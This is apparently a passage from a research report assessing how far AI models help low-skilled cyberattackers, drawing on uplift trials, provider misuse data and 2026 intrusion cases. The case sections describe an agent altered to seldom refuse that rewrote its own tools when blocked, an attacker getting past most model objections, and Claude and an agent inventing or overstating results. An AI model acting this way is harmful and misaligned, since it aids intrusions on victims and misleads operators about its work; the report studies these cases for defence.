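Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar case. Criminals had prepared an exploit for a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about, and planned to use it on a large scale. The code included a hallucinated severity score, a rating that security experts give to known flaws. Because of that score and the code's textbook style, Google's analysts were highly confident that a model had helped. They think their discovery may have prevented the attack, but they present the score as a clue to how the criminals wrote the code, not as what exposed the plan.

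### The March 2026 finding on alerts

In a March 2026 blog post by Alan Steer and Paul J, the NCSC returned to the subject of detection. The post was a joint effort with the UK AI Security Institute, as the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* confirms. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on the post, its main conclusion about detection was that AI-run attacks at the time set off noticeable security alerts and were relatively easy to detect where monitoring was effective.

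The post draws on AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial system that takes seven. With extra computing time, the best model completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps. According to the notes, the models did much worse at reverse engineering, cryptography and writing malware, subjects on which they had less training text. David C and Paul J would have recognised this weakness.

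This is the closest thing to an official answer on whether AI gives attackers away, and it partly supports the 2023 warning. But the notes don't link the alerts to wrong answers, and correct steps can trigger alerts too. The tests also used agents, which may take many more actions than a person who asks for advice and tries one thing at a time.

The finding is also dated. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulation. This doesn't prove that the model's attacks are any harder to detect, but it does mean the March statement describes weaker models than those of December 2026. The statement included the caution that the limits it listed "aren't permanent barriers".

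An attempt on the corporate network cost about £65, so an attacker detected at one company can easily afford to try another, unless the detection leads the police to them.

### Attackers whom nobody notices

The Huntress script was clumsy, but many security products would be less likely to recognise it than better-known software. These products identify a hostile program by its signature, a sort of fingerprint taken from a copy that somebody has already analysed, and a script that a model wrote for one attack has no signature on file. Huntress therefore advises defenders to look for behaviour, such as one account listing an entire network, which stays much the same whoever or whatever wrote the code. Huntress sells that kind of monitoring, but the reasoning is sound. A model's code may lower the chance of detection at one company and raise it at another, depending on which products they use.

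Attackers may also get away with poor work. IT-Online reports that HP researchers found formulaic, low-effort attacks made with AI getting past companies' defences. One explanation, quoted by MSSP Alert, is that attackers have little incentive to improve their malware while simple tactics are "good enough". According to VPN Central, IBM found malware, probably written by a model, that was used in a real ransomware attack. IBM considered it technically mediocre, but it still helped the criminals keep control of machines.

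Most samples favour attacks that were detected, but HP's researchers study threats that detection tools on a computer have missed and that HP's own protection then stops. Their sample excludes attacks noisy enough to alert those tools, so it can't show how often noise gives attackers away. It does show that those tools miss some careless AI-assisted attacks.

Noise from a wrong answer gives an attacker away only if somebody is watching for it. Steer and Paul J expected AI to increase attacks on "soft" targets sooner than on "hard" ones. If they are right, many of the extra attacks will hit organisations with nobody to read the alerts, and models' mistakes would mainly protect organisations that are already well defended.

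Most other investigators have the opposite problem to HP's, because they tend to see the attackers who slipped up. They report an attack as AI-assisted only if somebody detects it and recognises that AI was involved, and an attacker's carelessness makes both more likely. Without the placeholder and the odd title, Huntress might have assumed that a person wrote the script it found. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), a study of how criminals use AI, relies on logs of attackers' conversations with models, which the attackers had carelessly left on their own machines.

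If clumsy attacks are easier to detect, investigators' files can greatly overstate how common they are. For example, a model might help with 1,000 attacks, 200 of them clumsy. If investigators find and recognise half of the clumsy attacks but only one in 20 of the others, they will have 100 clumsy cases and 40 competent ones. About 71 per cent of the attacks in their files will be clumsy, compared with 20 per cent of all 1,000.

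Recognised cases seem scarce. The security company Sophos reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and found that only 34 did. In nearly all of those, criminals had disguised malware as a popular AI product, which requires no help from a model. Either few attackers used models against Sophos's customers that year, or those who did left little sign of it.

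A fault can expose an attacker to a company that handles the attack's traffic, even if the target notices nothing. Cisco Talos describes a bulk-mail operator who had a model build most of the system. Throughout the logs, the messages failed a standard check that lets email providers confirm who sent them, and Gmail eventually began limiting how many it accepted.

### What the provider can see

Questions to a language model can reveal an attack before it begins. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one person trying to find out the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer. It also saw APT45, a group linked to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. None of this research requires contact with a victim's network, so a victim's logs might not have recorded it.

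A wrong answer can give the attacker away because it leads to more questions. When an attempt fails, the user typically describes what happened, pastes in the error, and explains again what they were trying to do. Cisco Talos found a conversation in which somebody with little understanding of programming asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own home defences. During troubleshooting, the user contradicted this stated purpose by complaining that machines weren't connecting properly. The machines turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions that the user appeared to control. The user would have revealed much less if the first answer had been correct.

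Talos read that conversation on the attacker's machine and doesn't say whether the model's provider ever looked at it. Providers have too many conversations to read them all, so they rely on software to flag suspicious ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions that Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days to detect misuse.

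Software that flags attackers can flag far more innocent people, because attackers are a small share of users. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are attackers, and its software flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 9,000 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 12 is an attacker. Many of the innocent people will be security professionals, who ask the same questions for good reasons. Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that routine security work sets off Fable's safeguards. Somebody has to review the flagged accounts, and an attacker may finish before the reviewer reaches theirs.

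### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of such records comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found, and that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised the activity on each account and matched it to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, recording 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

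Most of the activity came before or outside the break-in. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) had used AI to write malware, while 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. The attacker in the NCSC's example, stuck deep in a network and asking for help, was therefore unusual among these users. For most of the others, the provider could have seen the work before there was anything for the eventual target to detect.

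Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. They take this to suggest that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if attackers hadn't changed.

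The score doesn't measure success. Guru and colleagues add its components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly even with no known victim. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 832 got what they wanted, or how often Claude gave them wrong answers.

Attackers' skill was only weakly related to the rest of their profile. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in them (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This is consistent with models taking people beyond their own abilities, but a novice who asked for help with 16 techniques may have failed to carry out most of them.

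The most dangerous users were hard to pick out for a similar reason. A state-sponsored group that used Claude to spy on targets in several countries received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to other software, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A provider that looks for the busiest or most varied accounts could miss an attacker like this.

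The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues kept the ones with enough detail to analyse, which may favour people who asked a lot of questions. Attackers Anthropic never noticed are missing, so nobody can work out from these figures what proportion of malicious users a provider catches, or how quickly.

Losing an account is a milder penalty than the one David C and Paul J had in mind. Neither version of the study reports any arrests, and a banned user can try to open another account or use a different model. Providers can do more by passing on what they learn. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, reports that Anthropic shares technical details with governments and other companies, and that its threat report of September 2026 included traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. A question typed into a chatbot may therefore eventually expose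 the attacker to the target as well.

### Questions the provider never receives

Providers have no records of an attacker who runs an open-weight model. The NCSC expects most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, so providers will have records of only some of their questions. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may deliberately use others. If so, the 832 accounts understate what such attackers do with AI.

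When attackers buy access from an unauthorised reseller, the provider still receives their questions, but under somebody else's account. Sophos (2026) has documented criminals selling access to several leading commercial models. Prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research described in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The provider can close such an account when it spots the misuse, but the account holder may be another victim.

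## Do novices do better with a model in controlled trials?

A provider's records show what attackers asked a model, but not how far they would have got without it. A randomised trial can estimate that by comparing similar groups with and without a model.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to test how much AI helps people below expert level carry out computer attacks. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

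The trial had three attack chains, and its challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours, according to the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

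The speeds are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. A weak novice who finishes only because of the model probably lowers the AI group's average speed, while a similar novice without a model never finishes and so isn't counted. The real speed-up could therefore be greater than 2.2.

The eight-hour limit also makes faster work look like greater skill. A novice who needs 12 hours unaided will fail, but one who works 2.2 times as fast will finish in about five and a half. The trial would count that as an attack the person could complete only with AI, although an attacker with more time would have finished without it.

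### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A difference that isn't significant could be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the trial was too small to show.

Suppose that half of the participants were novices, and that 12 of 39 completed the easiest chain without AI and 19 of 39 completed it with AI. These counts are invented, but they give the same difference of 18 points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates and *n* is the number of people in each group, the margin of error is

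*1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )*

The margin of error around the 18-point estimate is about 21 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −3 to 39 points. The results are therefore consistent with a model that slightly hindered novices or one that more than doubled their success rate. If the true effect were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only a little more than a third of the time. With four times as many people, the interval would shrink to between 7 and 29 points.

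The evidence that novices gain more than technical participants is weaker still. With 39 technical participants in each group as well, the interval for the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would run from about −17 to 43. Aguirre and colleagues call this evidence "limited".

The 18-point figure is still not established, because the trial compared several chains and skill levels, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too large.

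The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because a success rate near zero leaves less uncertainty about the true rate. If none of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true rate would probably be below about 4 per cent (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of people). Participants mostly still couldn't complete attacks beyond their own abilities, even with some of the best chatbots of 2025. These failures are the trial's best support for the NCSC's doubt, although they don't show whether the models failed because the topics were niche or because the chains were long.

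### Help with starting and help with continuing

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task.

AI that helps novices only with the first step of a task can raise the completion rate as much as AI that helps only with the later steps. In a hypothetical five-step task, half of the novices working without AI solve the first step, and 80 per cent of those who reach each later step solve it, so about 20 per cent finish (0.5 × 0.8⁴). If AI raises only the success rate on the first step, from 50 to 80 per cent, about 33 per cent finish (0.8⁵). About 33 per cent also finish if AI instead raises the success rate on each later step from 80 to 90 per cent (0.5 ×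 0.9⁴).

The difference matters for an attacker who is already past the first step, like the one in the NCSC's example. In the first case, that person's chance of finishing is 41 per cent, the same as without AI. In the second, it rises to 66 per cent. The trial therefore supports the fear that AI will bring in new attackers more than the fear that it will help one who is stuck.

The pattern could arise because the early stages of an attack are probably the best documented, so a model's answers may be more reliable there. The first questions may also have been easier. Fewer people reach the later questions, so there is less data on them, and a real uplift in execution could have gone unnoticed.

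It's also unclear how much of the gain came from motivation. A participant with little at stake may give up sooner than a criminal who expects a ransom, so encouragement from a chatbot might help the criminal less. But Aguirre and colleagues think persistence could matter outside the trial, and they advise companies to prepare for attackers who keep trying for longer.

### Refusals and wrong answers

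Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40 per cent (about 16 people, or one in five of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues found that this made participants less efficient. With only eight hours available, some may have run out of time as a result.

The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Yu and colleagues avoided this in their later trial by choosing a model that seldom interrupted authorised work, but their participants were penetration testers rather than novices. An attacker with an open-weight model may also meet fewer refusals. According to AISI, open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its 2025 tests, and the gap has since narrowed. If that is right, an attacker could download a model about as capable as the trial's best by the middle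 of 2026.

The uplift figures already account for wrong answers, because any time participants lost to hallucinations affects the AI group's completion rate and speed. But the participants attacked passive systems with no defenders to notice mistakes, so the trial can't show whether wrong answers get attackers caught sooner. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

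One of the few measurements of how much wrong answers can reduce uplift comes from biology. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They found that 31 of the 60 people with models who attempted one task had used the wrong materials or method, often after incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

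### Smaller experiments

Meta, which develops the Llama models, ran an earlier experiment on computer attacks. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees for *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds in other fields. Each participant spent an hour on one simulated attack without a model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

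The non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases. Neither change was statistically significant, because results varied so much from person to person that the experiment could detect only large effects. No non-expert completed a whole attack in either hour.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their results in the second hour. But some were short of time in that hour, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model while it was writing, which may have lowered their results. Wan and colleagues can't say which effect was larger.

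One expert's feedback was that the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". This closely matches the NCSC's point about niche topics, because the right exploit depends on the exact product and version, whereas a next step is often general knowledge.

An experiment in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) suggested that models helped novices get working code and commands more quickly, but that these users were poorly equipped to check for hallucinations. In the security competition studied by Tang and colleagues, hallucinations and broken code made participants trust the models less, especially those who knew more about such competitions.

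A more recent experiment deals with "script kiddies", opportunistic attackers with little skill. For *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a workshop paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, and experts checked that every step was feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet.

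Novices with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain is statistically significant because the whole interval is above zero, but its true size could be anything from a small fraction of a step to nearly two steps.

Che and colleagues also combined the results across tasks to estimate how often a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. The estimate was 59 per cent, with an interval from 46 to 72, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The result is not statistically significant, probably because there were only eight tasks.

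The two analyses are compatible, since both point to a benefit and the second is less able to detect one. The group with the code also did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would do better on at least seven about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence of some benefit is fairly good, but a handful of different results could have changed that conclusion.

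Counting steps rather than completed attacks makes a benefit easier to detect, which may be why this small experiment found a significant effect when the much larger RAND trial generally didn't. But an attacker who completes four steps out of five may achieve no more than one who completes three.

### Which group gains more

Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, weaker performers gained more. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. For example, if the top performers averaged five steps and the weaker ones three, the weaker ones would average nearly four with the code.

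Some of that gain may be regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked people by how well they did without the code, the bottom group will have included some who were merely unlucky, and such people tend to do better next time whatever help they get.

Results from a much larger competition point the other way. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports figures from Hack The Box, a company that runs security exercises, on 1,078 teams. The 120 teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the human-only teams in the same time. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less-skilled teams saw weaker results. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so an elite team that had set one up may have been better prepared in other ways too.

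| Study | Participants | Less skilled, with AI | More skilled, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 | 22% more phases completed | 6% fewer phases completed |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | 18 points more completed the easiest chain | 5 points more completed the easiest chain |
| Che and colleagues | 38, all novices | Weaker novices gained more | Stronger novices gained less |
| Mitchell | 1,078 teams | Weaker results | Up to 4.1 times as many tasks |

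Difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. Novices have the most room to improve on easy attacks, but on a hard attack they may fail even with help from a model that is enough for a skilled person to succeed. The Hack The Box competition had four levels of difficulty, so elite teams could keep gaining after the easy challenges ran out. Both patterns could be true, with models enabling novices to carry out simple attacks and skilled attackers to carry out difficult ones.

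### Applying the results to attackers today

The models in the RAND trial are out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour. They concluded that anyone who could install the software could now carry out attacks that novices and fairly technical users could not manage with the chatbots of 2025. Those models are no longer the strongest either. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, in December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that AISI had built.

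An uplift trial is hard to update. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but another trial needs new participants, who will have had more practice with AI than the last ones. One person who runs such trials, interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, May 2026 version), thinks readers confuse two questions. A trial measures how well people use AI for a task now, but someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice.

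The model may change even during a trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests although its name hadn't changed. If a provider tightens its safeguards halfway through a five-month trial, the later participants are using a different tool from the earlier ones.

Participants without AI may also cheat, since chatbots are easy to access. If the true uplift is 18 points and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses a model to the same effect, the trial will measure only 13.5 points (18 × 0.75). Participants with AI know that they have it and may try harder because they expect it to work, which would distort a measurement of the model's knowledge. But attackers also know when they have a model, so it may be right to include this effect when judging risk.

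Criminals don't volunteer for trials, so researchers have to recruit students, professionals or other stand-ins, who don't face the same rewards or risks, such as a ransom or arrest. Real attackers can spend weeks on a target, buy what they can't make, or switch to an easier victim. These options raise their success rate with or without a model, so it's hard to say whether trials overstate or understate how much a model helps.

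The tasks are also stand-ins for real attacks. The interviewee preparing the cybersecurity experiment worried that its simulated targets might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. RAND's three chains cover only a few of the ways to attack a company, and they leave out fraud and phishing, which need less technical skill.

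### From uplift to risk

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research relies too much on fixed benchmarks and should measure how much AI increases people's ability to do harm.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability becomes a serious risk only if attackers adopt it and it lets them do substantially more harm. Attackers are likely to adopt a capability that cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, needs little skill or helps them avoid being caught. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

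Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models of the time on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask during an attack. The models answered at least 90 per cent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4 52 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33 per cent. The marking relied partly on a program that looked for expected phrases and may have misjudged some answers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although those scores alone might have suggested that the models were dangerous. They gave this rating because the models mainly helped people learn known techniques faster, saved little money and didn't enable complete novices to carry out an attack from start to finish. The rating is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the RAND trial later found much the same on its harder chains.

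Lukošiūtė and Swanda give phishing as an example of a capability that had less effect than expected. Models could write convincing emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Another organisation's count fell suddenly when a provider of free web addresses closed. They infer that the difficulty of writing emails hadn't been holding criminals back. By the same reasoning, uplift on the first questions of an attack chain matters only if difficulty getting started is what keeps would-be attackers out.

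They also acknowledge the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. That objection has since grown stronger. By June 2026, little more than a year after the "moderate" rating, Sperisen and colleagues were describing complete attack challenges as accessible to people with no security expertise. But the rating applied to assistants that answer questions, whereas Claude Code had carried out the attacks itself.

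## What have low-skilled attackers done with models in practice?

Real attacks have no comparison group, so investigators must infer what an attacker could have done without a model. This inference is easiest when they can read the attacker's requests and see what the model did in response. In 2026, several attackers left such records where others could find them.

### Fourteen companies

One amateur broke into a server and used it to run two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against other targets. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's requests and the models' written reasoning, and documented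 break-ins at 14 or more companies.

The attacker's requests were mostly short and vague, and Claude worked out the details. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude researched the services a target had exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent did much of the technical work that the attacker appeared unable to do.

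He wasn't starting from nothing, though. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer whose server somebody broke into on 2 February 2026. The attacker's files contained other stolen copies, so he probably made a habit of taking over other people's agents. But the logs show that Claude was used in the February break-in too, so that break-in doesn't show what he could do unaided.

The published accounts describe few technical mistakes by the models, but the attacker had much less success making money than breaking in. After each break-in, Claude drafted a report estimating what the stolen data was worth, and the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit from it. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that he also tried to steal 4 million dollars in cryptocurrency and failed. Nothing in the logs confirms that he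 earned anything. If his goal was money, there is no evidence that he completed a single attack chain, although 14 companies lost control of their data.

The models' safeguards did little to stop the attacker. He was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old by June 2026. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, mostly when he asked about making money from the data, and he got past most of the objections. Claude's safeguards also interrupted the OALABS researchers several times while they were building software to read his logs.

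The server's owner found the attacker, and investigators identified him from his own questions. Neither happened because a model gave him a wrong answer. He had asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while asking about a possible intrusion on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa. David C and Paul J saw a similar danger in stored questions, where a harmless query can identify the person behind the others. In this case, though, investigators got the records from the server, not from the models' providers.

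### 1,801 orders in nine days

A second attacker left his records open to anyone on the internet. The security company SOCRadar found them and published its analysis on 20 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes the case in detail. The operator, a French speaker whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, spent nine days in November typing 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent that someone had altered so that it seldom refused. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, with only 41 refusals.

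*A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a hacker whose agent wrote the programs that searched for targets, broke into them and copied out the data. When something blocked the agent, it rewrote its tools without being told to. A novice couldn't do this kind of work with advice alone, and this hacker sometimes couldn't find the files that his own agent had produced.

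Some of this ability came from other people. SOCRadar had already seen a much more skilled French-speaking group use the same altered agent, so BabidiGhost benefited from that group's preparation as well as the model's knowledge. The specialised tools in *CritBench* helped weak models in a similar way, because an expert had already done the difficult part.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 targets closely. The agent had fully breached two, partly breached three, tried and failed to breach four, and only carried out reconnaissance on the other five. It therefore got at least partly into five of the nine it attacked. SOCRadar didn't choose the 14 at random, so that isn't a success rate for the whole operation.

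The successful attacks depended on victims neglecting basic security. An insurer lost its customer database because it had left a data dashboard open to the internet without installing a fix for a flaw known since 2023. Town halls lost about 8.6 gigabytes of archives through a storage system with a weak administrator password.

Ordinary defences stopped the agent elsewhere. It found 49 bank addresses but could reach none of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved sources. Eleven of its scripts failed against logins that required a second form of identification. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. Repeated attempts help only if there is some chance of success, and at the exchange there may have been none.

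SOCRadar first reported that the operation ended on 14 November, when the model's provider cut off the agent's access. A week later, the company published *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), which drew on a second server and showed that the operation was much larger and still running. Metabase is the dashboard program that the insurer had left unpatched. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026), the records run from 16 October to 25 November, and the agent took over 1,093 of the 19,979 Metabase servers it targeted.

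That is a success rate of about 5.5 per cent. The recorded bill for the model was about 27 dollars, so even if the operator had spent all of it on those servers, each takeover would have cost 2.5 cents. In the formula that Carlini and colleagues use, the model's fees hardly reduce the value of the attack, even with more than 18,000 failures. The formula also includes other costs, such as the operator's time and the work of the people who prepared the agent.

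The agent also got full control of the videoconferencing equipment of a United Nations office in Kenya and of the system that manages user accounts at a French local government body. The operator's campaign delivered 7,647 emails about fake tax fines, and he captured at least seven payment cards.

With more evidence, SOCRadar raised its assessment of his skill from low to "low-to-moderate". He had lost his own files and given careless instructions for nine days, which made him look less capable than he was, but he was also running at least 15 virtual servers.

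The agent fabricated results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only the successes for which it had other evidence. An operator who depends on the agent's reports can't easily tell which successes are real. He might try to sell data he doesn't have, or move on from a target believing the work is finished. But an invented success does him little harm if he has a thousand real ones.

### When the attacker meets a better-defended target

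Amazon's security staff investigated an attacker who did well until the victims put up some resistance. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Some organisations had several of these firewalls, which control the traffic between a company's network and the internet, so there were fewer victims than firewalls.

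The attacker found firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts that needed only a password. They didn't use any flaw in the firewalls themselves. From there they entered internal networks, and at several organisations they copied the complete database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers. Amazon considers this a possible preparation for ransomware but doesn't report that any followed.

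The attacker used at least two commercial models throughout to plan attacks, suggest commands and write software. There was so much software that Amazon would normally have expected a well-funded team of developers. It worked, but failed in unusual situations. Amazon rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools, but struggled to develop anything alone or to solve problems during an attack.

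In one instance, the attacker gave a model a map of a victim's entire internal network and working login details, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems the attacker couldn't get into. David C and Paul J imagined almost exactly this situation in 2023.

Amazon doesn't report whether that plan worked, but over the whole campaign the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. According to the attacker's notes, this was because victims had fixed the flaws, closed the connections that an attack needed, or were running software versions that a flaw didn't affect. At one victim, the attacker concluded that the most important systems were well protected and that there was no way to break into them.

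According to Amazon, the models' instructions were technically accurate. They failed because the victim's network differed from what the plan assumed, and the attacker didn't know how to adapt the plan. The NCSC's warning is mostly about false answers on obscure subjects, whereas these answers were right in general but wrong for a particular network. A more experienced attacker could sometimes have corrected them. Even a perfect model might not have helped against a fully patched system with no known way in.

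The attacker moved on whenever a target proved difficult, and lost little by doing so because there were so many other firewalls to try. An OECD entry with an AI-generated summary, *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026), presents the case as an example of AI lowering the barrier to large-scale cybercrime. That is a fair description of the 600 firewalls, but the attacker's notes show that AI did not make well-maintained networks easier to break into.

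Amazon found the campaign while looking for criminals' servers. The attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. As in the other two cases, the attacker's failure to protect their records exposed far more than any reported model error did.

### A skilled group and an unreliable model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work, and people made only a few important decisions. Anthropic found the group through its own monitoring.

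Claude was unreliable here too, sometimes overstating its findings or inventing results. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to attacks that run without human involvement.

An attacker who tries an invented password learns at once that it doesn't work, although the failed login leaves an entry in the victim's log. If a model labels public information as secret, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody who knows the subject reads it. A spy agency presumably has such people, but the operator in the SOCRadar case probably didn't have any.

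Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't demonstrate that, because its operators were skilled. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, argued that they must have been capable to connect the model to their tools and divide the attack into tasks it could manage. It also described their approach as very noisy, and complained that Anthropic had published no technical data that others could use to investigate.

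That complaint applies to much of the evidence from providers. Outsiders can't read the conversations, so they have to accept the company's account of how much the model did. Anthropic has reasons to describe its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective, although admitting that Claude invented results does little to support either description. Records from the attackers' own servers don't depend on a provider's account, but the companies that analyse them often sell security services.

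### New ability or greater volume

Vague requests are weak evidence that an attacker lacks skill. An expert may write carelessly if the agent does what they want anyway, and misspelt French is no evidence of how much someone knows about networks. Attackers show their limits more clearly when something goes wrong. Amazon's attacker, for example, couldn't repair a failed attempt.

Anthropic warns in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A political activist with stolen access to models, several unconnected criminals and a state spy had each kept up a campaign against many victims. Anthropic thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

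The table gives the investigators' view of each attacker's skill beside a judgement of what the model added.

| Case | Attacker's own skill | New ability for the attacker | More speed or volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 companies (OALABS) | Inexperienced | Probably | Yes |
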